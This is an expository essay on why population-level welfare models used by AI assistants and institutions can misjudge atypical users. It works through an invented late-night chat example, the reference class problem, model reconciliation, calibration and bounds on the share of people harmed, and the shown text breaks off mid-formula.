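# Applying population-level welfare models to individuals, and why they fail atypical users

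## What does it mean to say that people like you are better off with something?

Much ordinary advice rests on what happened to other people. A doctor recommends a drug because patients who took it in a trial did better than those who did not. An employer enrols new staff in a pension plan because most people end up glad of the savings. An AI assistant that talks to millions of people can reason the same way about sleep, money, friendships or when to stop chatting for the night. Each of these relies on a population-level welfare model, which is a rule or trained model that uses data on many people to predict which option will leave one particular person better off.

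The reasoning is often sound, and often there is nothing better to go on. But it has several steps, and it helps to write them out:

1. Somebody measures an outcome that stands in for how well people's lives are going.
2. In some group of people, an option raises that outcome on average.
3. This person belongs to the group.
4. So the option is better for this person.
5. So the system recommends the option, makes it the default, or steers the person towards it.

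### An invented example

Suppose that a company runs a chat assistant, and that some of its users turn up distressed late at night. At present the assistant keeps talking to them. The company is considering a change, option X: the assistant ends the chat and urges the user to call a friend. For a few weeks the company picks between the two at random, and the next morning it asks everyone whether they feel better. Under the status quo 60% say yes. Under X, 66% do. (The company, the assistant and all the numbers are invented.)

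X looks like the kinder design on those figures. But the company does not know that one in ten of these users has nobody they could call at that hour.

| Users | Share | Feel better if the chat continues | Feel better under X | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have someone to call | 90% | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Have no one to call | 10% | 60% | 30% | −30 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 60% | 66% | +6 points |

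The bottom row is the weighted average of the two above it (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66), and it is the only row the company can see.

Some terms from statistics help to say what that row means. Take one user, Ana. She could have the morning that follows a long chat or the morning that follows option X. These are her potential outcomes, and only one of them will ever happen. The difference between them is the individual effect of X on Ana. If a better morning counts as 1 and any other morning as 0, then

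individual effect = outcome under X − outcome under the status quo,

which for Ana must be +1, 0 or −1. The average effect is the mean of the individual effects over the whole population. Here it is +0.06, which is not the effect on any actual user. The company can estimate it without ever observing an individual effect, because chance made the two sets of users alike on average. A conditional average effect is the same mean taken only among people who share the same recorded features. It would be +0.10 for users with someone to call and −0.30 for users without, if the company had recorded which was which. How many individual people X leaves worse off is a further question, and these averages do not settle it.

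An atypical user responds to an option differently from the people the model groups them with. They need not belong to a recognised minority. For example, a nurse who works nights and moved to a new city last month may look like everyone else in the company's records but have nobody to call at two in the morning.

### What each step takes for granted

The outcome in the first step is a welfare proxy, meaning something measurable that stands in for how well someone's life goes, such as a mood rating or a return visit. Anyone who uses a proxy assumes that it rises and falls with the person's welfare, and over the right period. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) provides an example. The company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It also says that less time in the product is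 often a sign that it worked. Both can be true of users as a group, but one user's return visit might mean that yesterday's answer helped or that it didn't.

A richer measure is hard to find. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) note in *Positive Alignment* that research on flourishing covers physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, and that what makes a life good may vary with culture, personal development and circumstance.

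Saying that an option raises the outcome on average implies that the option caused the rise. Random assignment supports that claim in the invented example. Simply comparing users who log off early with users who don't would not, because those who log off early may have been less upset to begin with. Calling X an improvement because of the average gain of 6 points also makes a moral assumption, that ten-point gains for most users outweigh thirty-point losses for a minority.

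To say that people like Ana are better off with something, someone has to choose which group counts as people like her, because everyone belongs to many groups. Applying the group's result to Ana then assumes that the effect on her has the same sign as the average effect. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe the same morning of hers both with and without the thing in question.

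The last step is to act on the prediction. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, illustrates the usual justification with a pension plan that enrols employees by default and lets them opt out. The argument is that the employer coerces nobody, because every option remains, and that welfare rises if the plan makes lives better on average. Koralus questions this argument, and one objection he considers is that some people stay in the plan only because they never look at the paperwork, so they get the default whether or not the average result applies to them.

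Whether a recommendation is milder than a default depends on how people treat it. For users who follow recommendations exactly, being advised differs little from being steered. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users appeared to carry out word for word.

### A wrong measure and a wrong transfer

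The inference can fail through a proxy error, where the measure misses what matters to anyone, or through a transfer error, where the measure is good but the average does not hold for this person.

If feeling better the next morning is what matters, then the harm to users with nobody to call is purely a transfer error. But suppose a call to a friend lifts people's mood for a day while the trouble that kept them awake gets worse. Then the company has made a proxy error, which also harms users with plenty of friends. Fixing one error doesn't fix the other. Even with a perfect measure of wellbeing, the company could find that X helps on average, adopt it, and advise a tenth of its distressed users to call a friend when they have nobody to call.

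Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay on AI and paternalism, cites John Stuart Mill's argument that outsiders who interfere in someone's life rely on "general presumptions", which are likely to be wrong or misapplied. A presumption can be wrong about everybody, or it can be right in general but misapplied to a particular person.

A measure that is bad overall can be worse for some users than for others. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests chat assistants on simulated users, and in its travel tasks it compares an automatic reward with a score for how well the assistant met each user's needs. Across 19 models, the two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.63). The reward mainly recorded whether the assistant committed to a choice at all, which is a proxy error, since nobody wants a booking just for the sake of having one. But the paper also describes a type of simulated user, the "concise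 decider", who wants a reason before an irrevocable choice. Holding back with this user raises an assistant's needs score but lowers its reward.

### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Before that, the measure rose and fell with the thing it was meant to track, but people who try to raise only the measure will find ways to do so without improving that thing.

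Suppose mood ratings track wellbeing quite well across a thousand users. Individual ratings will still be off. For example, one user gives high marks out of politeness, and another, who is grieving, gives low marks to a conversation that did her good. These errors may largely cancel in the average, in which case the company can fairly use it to compare two designs. But they don't cancel when an assistant tries to raise each user's own rating. The assistant will do more of whatever raises that rating, even when a higher rating doesn't mean the user is better off, so the grieving user will get cheerful distraction every night.

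Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting answer ("they're probably just busy") need not be wrong on any one evening, and a rater who judges only that answer will prefer it. Over weeks, repeated reassurance can delay an honest look at the relationship, and a test that scores single answers can't detect that delay. They argue that developers train on plentiful signals, such as engagement and perceived helpfulness, because the outcomes people care about arrive late and are hard to observe.

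### Systems on paper and in use

As a remedy, Anderson and colleagues propose that providers of language models offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that they optimise and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. Success would mean less regret or steady progress towards the user's goals. Providers would measure it by following up days or weeks later, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale alongside outcomes specific to the decision.

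They describe several training signals that take increasing resources to produce. The first uses features of single replies that psychology links to wellbeing, such as whether a reply helps the user live with uncertainty. The next is a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The last compares whole conversations by their later results. All of these could reduce proxy error, but none removes the transfer problem. The predictive model is plainly a population-level welfare model, because it would learn from how other people's conversations ended and apply the lesson to this one.

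Other researchers start from the individual. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built an agent called Dawn that takes screenshots of a person's computer use over several days. A language model turns these into observations, groups those into guesses about motives, and then groups the guesses across days. Dawn uses the result to propose help that the person has not asked for. Twelve participants rated 140 proposed actions, half from Dawn and half from an agent that knew only the context of the task. On a seven-point scale for meeting underlying needs, Dawn's proposals averaged 4.60 and the other agent's 3.84, while both scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. The result is encouraging but small, and the ratings show what participants thought of the proposals, not whether their lives went better as a result.

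Watching one person closely doesn't get rid of general presumptions either. One participant was told that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and that this was bad for him. He agreed that there was a tension but not that it was bad for him, and asked the researchers, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?" That judgement must have come from something other than his screenshots, presumably a general idea of how a researcher should spend his evenings. Another participant found several of the inferences skewed because Dawn had observed her only during spring break, which was an unrepresentative sample of her own days.

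*Anticipate and Learn* (2026) describes agents that predict what a user will need next, though it tests them on synthetic scenarios rather than real histories. The paper suggests that the benefits are most plausible when users have stated their goals and the agent decides when to speak up based on value to the user, not engagement. It also calls for explicit consent before an agent uses its memory of someone to anticipate their needs.

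A deployed feature is fairly close to the invented example. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an option that lets adult users nominate someone the company may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers see a serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection is among the most important protective factors against suicide, which is a finding about populations. But the feature also requires the user to name a person and that person to accept, which gives OpenAI information about the individual user that the invented company lacks.

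Even so, an empty contact field may mean that a user has nobody to nominate, or only that the user never found the setting. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither the reporter nor the editor had ever received a prompt about the feature, and that a colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. ChatGPT may also encourage people in difficulty to reach out to people they trust, whether or not they have nominated a contact.

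### Who gets to decide

Nearly all of these authors see the danger of paternalism, and most respond by letting users choose. Anderson and colleagues would let users pick the assistant's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant pushes back, it should briefly explain why, and the user can overrule it. They concede that this does not remove all paternalism, since defaults, labels and framing still steer people. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to hold them to their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines the goals. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) would give conversational agents a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the user's best interests first. It considers the worry that such an agent would refuse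 to recommend a vape to an adult who wants one, and replies that a fiduciary is an adviser and not a moral authority. OpenAI describes its approach to personal challenges as "guiding—not deciding". If a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through rather than give an answer.

Sunstein (2026), a legal scholar who co-wrote *Nudge*, makes the most confident case for steering in *Liberal AI*. He argues that AI-powered "Choice Engines" could help people overcome poor information and behavioural biases while leaving them free to choose. He says that consumers care about different things, and sees this as a reason to insist on a high degree of freedom.

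The Cosmos Institute essay objects that somebody must first define the unbiased chooser the engine is supposed to serve, and that in practice the engine will supply the definition. This matters for atypical users because someone who declines a recommendation that doesn't suit her looks, from the outside, much like someone who declines it out of bias. Koralus worries more broadly that nudging on the scale AI allows would stop people from learning through their own varied choices. He would prefer systems that ask good questions.

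Choice and consent mainly affect the last step of the inference, whether the system may act on its prediction. They do not make the prediction true, since a user can gladly opt in to a wellbeing mode and still be someone the average does not fit. The right to overrule the system helps her if she can tell that the advice is wrong for her and can still say so. Once option X has ended the chat, a user with nobody to call can't explain that, though it would take her only one line.

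## Which group counts as people like you?

Before the company can say what is good for people like Ana, it has to decide who those people are. Ana is 23, lives alone, works shifts and opened the app at two in the morning. She belongs to a separate group of users for each of these features, to groups that combine them, and to many others based on features nobody has recorded. Option X may have a different average effect in each group. When someone uses a group's statistics to predict something about one of its members, the group is called a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one is called the reference class problem.

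Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, traces the problem to John Venn in the nineteenth century and Hans Reichenbach in the twentieth. It arose for people who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. One person's future happens only once, so they have to use the rate in some class that the person belongs to, and that rate differs from class to class. In a standard example, William Smith wants to know whether he will be alive in 15 years. He is a 40-year-old American man and a heavy smoker, and those two groups have very different survival rates.

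Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class that has "suitable statistics". *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) illustrates the rule with Eric, a patient with jaundice. If 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and the doctor has no figures for a narrower group, she should put Eric's chance of hepatitis at 80%. If she has figures for jaundiced patients of Eric's age, she should use those instead.

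The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of every major interpretation of probability run into this problem, not just the frequency definition. People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, for example, face a similar choice when they decide what to believe before seeing the data. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, recounts Hájek's proposal that probabilities are always conditional on some description. On that view, one figure for Ana as a young person doesn't contradict another for Ana as a person who lives alone. But an assistant that must either end or continue the chat still needs a way to choose which figure to act on. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, quotes Hájek's view that the prospects for a theory of the right classes are "dim".

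### When two groups overlap

Suppose the company tested option X on 4,000 distressed users, half under each design, and recorded everyone's age and whether they live alone. It would still not know which users have someone they can call.

| Users | Number | Feel better if the chat continues | Feel better under X | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4,000 | 60% | 66% | +6 points | 1.5 points |
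| Live alone | 600 | 60% | 50% | −10 points | 4 points |
| Under 25 | 800 | 60% | 68% | +8 points | 3 points |
| Both | 12 | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 29 points |

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true figure because of who happened to be in the test. The standard errors for people who live alone and for people under 25 are small enough to take the differences seriously. So X looks bad for Ana when she is grouped with people who live alone, but good when she is grouped with people under 25.

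Reichenbach's rule works when one class contains the other, as the class of jaundiced patients contains jaundiced patients of Eric's age. But neither of the classes "people who live alone" and "people under 25" contains the other, so neither is narrower under the rule. Most people who live alone are over 25, and most people under 25 live with somebody. Counting features doesn't settle which class is narrower either. Buchholz repeats Hájek's example of men who weigh more than 80 kilograms and men with dark hair: each class adds one feature to "men", but it doesn't follow that they are equally narrow.

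The obvious next move is to look at people who are both young and living alone. There were 12 of them, six under each design, and three of each six felt better the next morning. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 6 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 6) ≈ 0.29,

or 29 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from 57 points worse to 57 points better, which covers anything the company might have guessed before it ran the test. To get the standard error down to 5 points it would need about 200 such people under each design. Statisticians usually handle small groups by partial pooling, which pulls the group's own result towards the average of all groups, but that leaves most of the answer for these 12 to come from other people.

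The word "suitable" matters in Reichenbach's rule because a narrower class resembles Ana more closely but contains fewer people to learn from. Always preferring the narrower class eventually leads to a class with one member. An American court used such a class in the case of Charles Shonubi, which Buchholz recounts. Officers arrested Shonubi at Kennedy airport in New York in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount he had smuggled. The first estimate multiplied the last load by eight, and a higher court threw out the resulting sentence for lack of "specific evidence". A later estimate used the loads of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. Critics asked why the class should not have been all smugglers at that airport, Nigerian smugglers at any airport, or toll collectors, which was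 Shonubi's day job.

Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, suggested a different test, which Buchholz also describes. He proposed splitting a class only by facts that change the probability in question, until no such fact is left, and using the broadest class that results. In the invented example, that fact is whether someone has anybody to call. People who do gain 10 points, and people who don't lose 30. Half of the people who live alone have nobody to call, so their average effect is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10. Among people under 25 the share is one in twenty, so the average is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = +8. The averages differ only because the two groups combine the same two effects in different proportions. Salmon's test would lead the company to ask Ana whether she has anybody to call, but only if the company knew that the question mattered.

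Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can escape the problem in some settings. They can use very many features for each person, which is like using a very narrow class. Some also fit their training data perfectly yet still predict new cases well, where older methods would have memorised the quirks of a small sample. Buchholz limits the claim to predictions in data-rich settings. The company can check a network's prediction that Ana will feel better tomorrow by asking her tomorrow, but it can't check a prediction of her individual effect this way.

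### Setting two models against each other

A company with millions of users trains a model to assign reference classes rather than choosing one for each person by hand. That might seem to make things worse, because two equally accurate models can give the same person very different predictions. Computer scientists call this predictive multiplicity, and it means someone could get opposite advice depending on which model the company happened to deploy.

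*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) cites a comparison of three validated scores for the risk of coronary heart disease. Guidelines recommend aspirin for patients at high risk but not for those at low risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the advice depended on which score the doctor used, and the scores agreed more often about men than about women. The scores predict heart disease, not the effect of aspirin, so they disagree about who is at risk and only indirectly about whom aspirin helps.

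Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that making many predictions in fact eases the problem. They separate the question of what to predict for one individual, which they agree that data cannot settle, from the question of whether an institution can be stuck with two equally well-supported models that disagree about a lot of people. Their answer to the latter is no, because the disagreement itself shows where to test the models. The procedure goes like this:

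1. Find everyone for whom the two models' predictions differ by more than some chosen margin.
2. Split these people according to which model gives the higher prediction, and keep the larger of the two sets.
3. Compare each model's average prediction for that set with what actually happened to the people in it. The two averages are more than the margin apart, so at least one model must be wrong by more than half the margin.
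4. Shift the wrong model's predictions for everyone in the set by whatever amount makes their average correct.
5. Repeat with the corrected model until the two models differ about only a small share of people.

The company could apply this method with a margin of 10 points. Its household model predicts that 50% of people who live alone and 69% of everyone else will feel better under X. Its age model predicts 68% for people under 25 and 66% for everyone older. The two models' predictions differ by more than the margin only for the 600 people who live alone. The age model predicts that about 66% of them will feel better under X, but only 50% did in the test, so the company lowers that model's predictions by 16 points for this group. Ana's prediction from the age model drops from 68% to 52%, which is within the margin of the household model's 50%. Both models also give her a 60% chance of a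 better morning if the chat continues, so both now imply that X is worse for her.

The process cannot go on forever. Each correction lowers the model's Brier score, the average squared gap between its predictions and the outcomes, again counted as 1 or 0. If the set makes up a share μ of all users and the correction has size Δ, the score falls by μ × Δ², which here is 0.15 × 0.16², or about 0.004. As long as the models still differ widely about many people, each correction must lower the score by at least a fixed amount. The score can't fall below zero, so eventually the models no longer differ widely about many people.

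Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, had already proved the general result. Given enough data, the procedure very probably ends with two models that are at least as accurate as the originals and that nearly agree about nearly everyone. The amount of data needed depends on how close the agreement has to be, not on how complicated the models are or how many facts the records contain. Roth and Tolbert give an example in which both models start with a Brier score of 0.1 or lower. Agreement within 5 points for 95% of people then takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points, ignoring constant factors. A large service could easily collect that much data, but a test with 4,000 users could only achieve looser agreement.

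Ordinary training can still produce predictive multiplicity. Roth and colleagues explain that it arises because developers pick the best model of some fixed form, such as a decision tree of limited depth, and several models of that form may do equally well. The procedure avoids this problem because the corrected model need not keep that form. But somebody has to decide to run the procedure, and needs a second model to compare with the first.

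Chang and colleagues extend the method from outcomes to conditional average effects, which are what a company deciding about option X wants to know. The data never contain anyone's individual effect, so they estimate one for each person by taking the average result among people with the same recorded features who had the treatment and subtracting the average among those who did not. The original procedure can then run on these estimates instead of outcomes. For someone like Ana, though, the estimate would come from the same 12 people as before, with the same error of 29 points. In an appendix, they compare treated and untreated people within larger sets, which avoids that problem and suits a randomised test well.

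Estimating an effect still takes more data than estimating an average outcome, because the difference between the averages of two halves of a group has four times the variance of the average over the whole group. Chang and colleagues present their work as a position paper, without experiments, and concede that the method may perform worse where data are sparse or biased.

### What agreement is worth to an unusual user

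Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey who objects to their method. Two reconciled models agree to within 1 point about 99% of people, but Kasey is in the remaining 1% and asks why he should be satisfied. They admit that they can say nothing about his true probability, but they can promise that few people are in his position. An institution can therefore afford to spend more on those cases, perhaps by sending them to a panel of experts, or it can give each person the benefit of the doubt and use the more favourable prediction.

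This helps an atypical user because the disagreement at least marks her as someone to treat carefully. But 1% of ten million users is 100,000 people, and no panel of experts will be available to consider them all late at night. In the invented company, a leftover share of 10% would be large enough to include every user who has nobody to call.

Giving someone the benefit of the doubt is also hard when it's unclear which prediction favours them. A prisoner hoping for parole plainly wants the lower prediction of reoffending. But if one model predicts that Ana will do well under X and another predicts that she won't, acting on the more optimistic prediction means ending her chat, which helps her only if that prediction is right.

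Roth and colleagues add in a footnote that the leftover share is a share of people like those in the sample. If users with nobody to call rarely answer the morning survey, they could make up a much larger part of the company's users than of its data.

Ana may be worse off if the models agree about her, as they did in the worked example. Of the 600 people who live alone, 588 are 25 or older, and data about their mornings determined the prediction for the 12 who are younger. Perhaps young people who live alone mostly have friends who are awake at that hour. In that case X would help them, and both models are now wrong about Ana in the same direction, whereas one was right before the procedure ran. She also no longer stands out as a disputed case.

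Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees agreement but not truth. The corrections stop once the available models agree, which might be long before either is right. They give the example of a place where it rains on half of all days. Each day might have a 50% chance of rain, or God might have picked the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's chance was always either 0 or 100%. Nobody could tell which was true from weather records.

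The procedure also doesn't test anything that both models leave out. If neither model uses the fact that some people have nobody to call, the two may never disagree about those people as a group, and the loss of 30 points stays hidden inside the averages. In reply to a related objection, Roth and colleagues say that if the records leave out something crucial about a person, one should add it, and that doing so takes no extra data. That is mathematically right, but somebody first has to realise that the missing fact is crucial, ask users about it, and build a model that uses the answer.

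The method may help unusual users most by letting outsiders challenge a model. Roth and colleagues say that anyone who thinks a model is flawed can propose a rival, and shared data will show which is wrong where the two differ. Suppose a charity that works with isolated people proposed a model predicting bad mornings under X for users with nobody to call. If the company had asked users whether they had anyone to call, its own test results would refute its model for a tenth of them. Ana could not refute the model by herself, because one bad morning is consistent with almost any prediction.

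### What a score means for one person

Perhaps the company could stop looking for Ana's group and require only that its predictions be right on average in each of several groups. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of feeling better do feel better. It is calibrated within groups if this holds separately in each group, such as people who live alone and people who don't. Writers on fair algorithms often say that such scores "mean the same thing" whoever receives them.

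Hu argues that this is the reference class problem again, with an answer assumed but never defended. Her example is a risk score that is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Emily, a white 20-year-old woman, has a score of 8, which should mean an 80% chance of the outcome. Among people with that score, 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds have the outcome, but only 67.5% of women and 70% of white 20-year-old women do. Emily belongs to all of these groups, so calibration by race isn't enough to establish what her 8 means. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every group, because one can always group together the people any other predictor got wrong.

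Reichenbach's rule settles Emily's case at 70%, because white 20-year-old women are a subset of all the other groups. But it does so only because Hu's example stops at three features and provides good figures for every combination of them. If we also learn that Emily has a disability, the question of which group to use is open again, and the figures for the narrower group may not exist.

A technique called multicalibration makes a model correct on average in each of a large collection of overlapping groups. The company could then have one model that is right on average both for people who live alone and for people under 25, which neither of its original models is. But the rarer the rarest group is, the more data the technique needs, and the 12 people in Ana's group are 0.3% of the test. Hu accepts that accounting for more groups may make predictions more accurate. In a note on Roth and colleagues,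 she denies that it determines what an individual's score means, since an imperfect model will always be miscalibrated in some groups. The two sides disagree less than it seems, since Roth and Tolbert say themselves that their method cannot remove the problem for individuals.

Höltgen doesn't think this is really a problem. On his account, a probability is the output of a method, which includes a choice of what to take into account, and never a fact about a person that a forecaster might discover. A method is useful if it gets the number of events right across the sets of cases someone cares about. Different methods achieve this on different sets, so one picks the sets and then a method to match. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on figures for women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks she was right to treat that as her own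 risk, provided she understood that the number depended on a method.

He illustrates the use of such numbers with an umbrella. Getting wet without one lowers wellbeing by 3 units, and carrying one on a dry day lowers it by 1, so carrying the umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated, someone who follows this rule for many days will do as well overall as they expected from the forecasts, and better than with any other cut-off.

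The sums for option X happen to be the same. Ending the chat lowers welfare by 30 points for a user with nobody to call, and continuing it lowers welfare by 10 points for a user with somebody to call. So the assistant should keep talking whenever the chance that the user has nobody to call is above 25%. It should keep talking if it groups Ana by household, which puts her chance at 50%, but end the chat if it groups her by age, which puts her chance at 5%.

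Höltgen's approach handles this well for the company, which can compare the two ways of predicting by their results over thousands of nights. Predicting by age, it would end the chat for everyone, for an average gain of 6 points. If it predicted by household instead, it would exempt the people who live alone, and the average gain would rise to 7.5. That is a good reason for the company to predict by household, but the reason is about the total, and the company chose which sets of cases matter. A user with an unusual life would probably care more about a set made up of her own nights.

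Höltgen concedes that his approach is harder to defend when someone faces only a few grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer. Nobody can count on calibration over so few decisions, though a method's good past record is still some reason to trust it. He suggests that it may be sensible to be more risk-averse in such cases. On a night when Ana is badly distressed, that would favour keeping the chat open at least long enough to ask whether there is anyone she can call.

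## What does an average benefit tell one person?

Suppose the assistant asks, and Ana says there is a friend she could call. She then belongs to the 90% of users for whom option X raises the share of good mornings from 60% to 70%, and the company has no better group to put her in. X may still do her no good. The 10-point gain could mean that X turns a bad morning into a good one for one in ten of these users and changes nothing for the rest. It could also mean that X does that for four in ten and spoils the morning for another three in ten.

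More users would not help the company find out which is true, because it sees each user's morning either after a long chat or after X, never both. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) credits the phrase to a 1986 paper by Paul Holland. Random assignment solves the problem for averages, but an individual effect depends on how the two outcomes are paired in the same person, and even a perfect experiment with unlimited users provides no information about that.

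The company could try both designs on Ana on different nights, but any difference might come from the nights rather than the designs. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, describe a drug trial in which each volunteer took each of two formulations twice. The researchers could estimate the difference between the formulations for each volunteer, but the average over all volunteers was a better guide than those individual estimates.

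The table shows two populations that would produce exactly the results the company got when it tested X on everyone.

| How the user's morning would go | If X harms nobody | If X harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Better under either design | 60% | 26% |
| Better only under X | 6% | 40% |
| Better only if the chat continues | 0% | 34% |
| Not better under either design | 34% | 0% |

In both columns, 60% of users feel better if the chat continues and 66% feel better under X. In the first column, X is a modest improvement that harms no one. In the second, it changes how the morning goes for three quarters of users, and nearly half of those would have been better off without it.

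### How many people might a change harm?

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies the number that differs between those columns, the fraction negatively affected. This is the share of people whom a change leaves worse off than they would have been without it. When the outcome is either good or bad, these are the people who would have a good outcome under the status quo and a bad one under the change, so their individual effect is −1. Kallus gives the example of a website test in which half of the users shown each version click. The new version might affect nobody, or it might cause one half of users to click and stop the other half from clicking. He argues that an average effect of zero doesn't show that a change is harmless.

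He proves that data can determine the fraction negatively affected only in degenerate cases, where, within every group of people with the same recorded features, at least one of the two options leads to the same outcome for everybody. For example, if every user in a group felt better when the chat continued, then everyone in that group who felt bad under X would have been harmed by X. When outcomes vary under both options, some of the people who do badly under X would have done badly anyway, and nobody can tell how many.

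What the data do provide is a range. For a change from the status quo to X, Kallus's bounds are

lower bound = −mean of min(conditional average effect, 0),

upper bound = mean of min(success rate without X, failure rate with X),

where both means run over all users, and each user contributes the figure for people with the same recorded features.

The lower bound holds because the average effect in a group equals the share of people X helps minus the share it harms. If the average effect is −30 percentage points, X must harm at least 30% of the group, and it harms exactly 30% if it helps nobody. If the average effect is positive, X might harm nobody, so the group adds nothing to the bound. Taking the minimum with zero before averaging keeps one group's gains from offsetting another group's losses.

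The upper bound holds because anyone X harms would have a good morning without it and a bad one with it. The harmed therefore can't outnumber either the people who do well without X or the people who do badly with it. The bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data, however much data there is.

If the company records no features, all its users form a single group. The average effect is +6 points, so the share of users who would succeed without X but fail with it could be as low as 0. That share can be at most 34%, because the success rate without X is 60% and the failure rate with it is 34%.

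Now suppose the company records who has someone to call. For users who do, the average effect is +10 points and the share harmed lies between 0 and 30%. For users who don't, the average effect is −30 points, the success rate without X is 60% and the failure rate with it is 70%, so the share harmed lies between 30% and 60%. Weighting the groups by size gives

lower bound = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 3%,

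upper bound = 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 33%.

The company could give X only to users with someone to call. That would raise the overall success rate to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 60% = 69%, the highest rate it can achieve with the features it has.

| Who gets X | What the company has recorded | Feel better | Worse off than under the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Nothing | 66% | 0% to 34% |
| Everyone | Who has someone to call | 66% | 3% to 33% |
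| Only users with someone to call | Who has someone to call | 69% | 0% to 27% |

Even under the improved policy, up to 27% of all users could be worse off than if the company had changed nothing. They would all be people like Ana, who have a friend to call and for whom X is better on average. Kallus shows more generally that when each group gets the option with the better average for that group, it is always possible that the policy harms nobody, and usually also possible that it harms many.

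These figures treat the success rates as exact. In practice a company would have to estimate them, which adds sampling error to a range that would exist even if the rates were known exactly. Kallus provides a machine learning method for estimating the bounds. If some of the models it uses are wrong, the method generally still produces valid bounds, though wider ones than necessary.

Kallus applies his lower bound on the share of people harmed to a large French experiment. Unemployed people received standard benefits, access to publicly run counselling or access to privately run counselling, and the outcome was whether they found work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, so a government might make the switch, especially if it also saved money. Without any data on people's features, the lower bound was zero. When Kallus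 used features recorded beforehand, which were only somewhat informative, the bound and the lower end of its confidence interval both rose above zero. So the switch would leave some people unemployed who would have found a job under the private programme. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

They were not enough to identify everyone harmed. Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose conditional average effect is zero or negative, since they account for all of the lower bound. For the invented company, that means users with nobody to call. The company has no similar way to find the people X might harm among the other 90%.

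### How the worst-affected do

A company might also want to know how X affects the users it helps least or harms most. Kallus defines the average effect on the worst-affected share as the lowest average effect of any group of a given size, even if no one could identify the group's members. When the outcome is either good or bad, this can be calculated from the average effect and the fraction negatively affected. If X harms no more than a tenth of users, the worst-affected tenth consists of everyone it harms and some people it doesn't affect, so the average loss in that tenth is the share of all users harmed divided by 0.10.

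Once the company knows who has someone to call, it knows that X harms at least 3% of users. If those are the only people harmed, the worst-affected tenth loses an average of 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.30, or 30 points. If X harms 10% or more, everybody in the worst-affected tenth loses a good morning, an average loss of 100 points. So although X gains 6 points overall, its worst-affected tenth loses between 30 and 100 points on average.

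Kallus notes that the average over the worst-affected users is most interesting when outcomes aren't simply good or bad. With a ten-point mood rating, the fraction negatively affected would count a user who drops from 7 to 6 the same as one who drops from 9 to 2. The average would reflect the difference.

### Narrower ranges at the price of an assumption

A range of 0 to 30% is not much use to Ana. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, point out that Kallus's lower bound is always zero for a group with a positive average effect. People in such a group are the ones likely to get the treatment, so the bound is uninformative where someone would want to use it. In their example, a drug helps 80% of one group and harms the other 20%. It helps 60% of a second group and harms nobody. The conditional average effect is +0.6 in both groups.

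To narrow the range, they add an assumption about the correlation between the two potential outcomes among people with the same recorded features. A high correlation means that the people who would do well without the treatment are mostly the same people who would do well with it, which leaves little room for harm. If p₀ is the success rate without the treatment, p₁ is the success rate with it, and ρ is the correlation, then

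share harmed = p₀(1 − p₁) − ρ√(p₀(1 − p₀)p₁(1 − p₁)).

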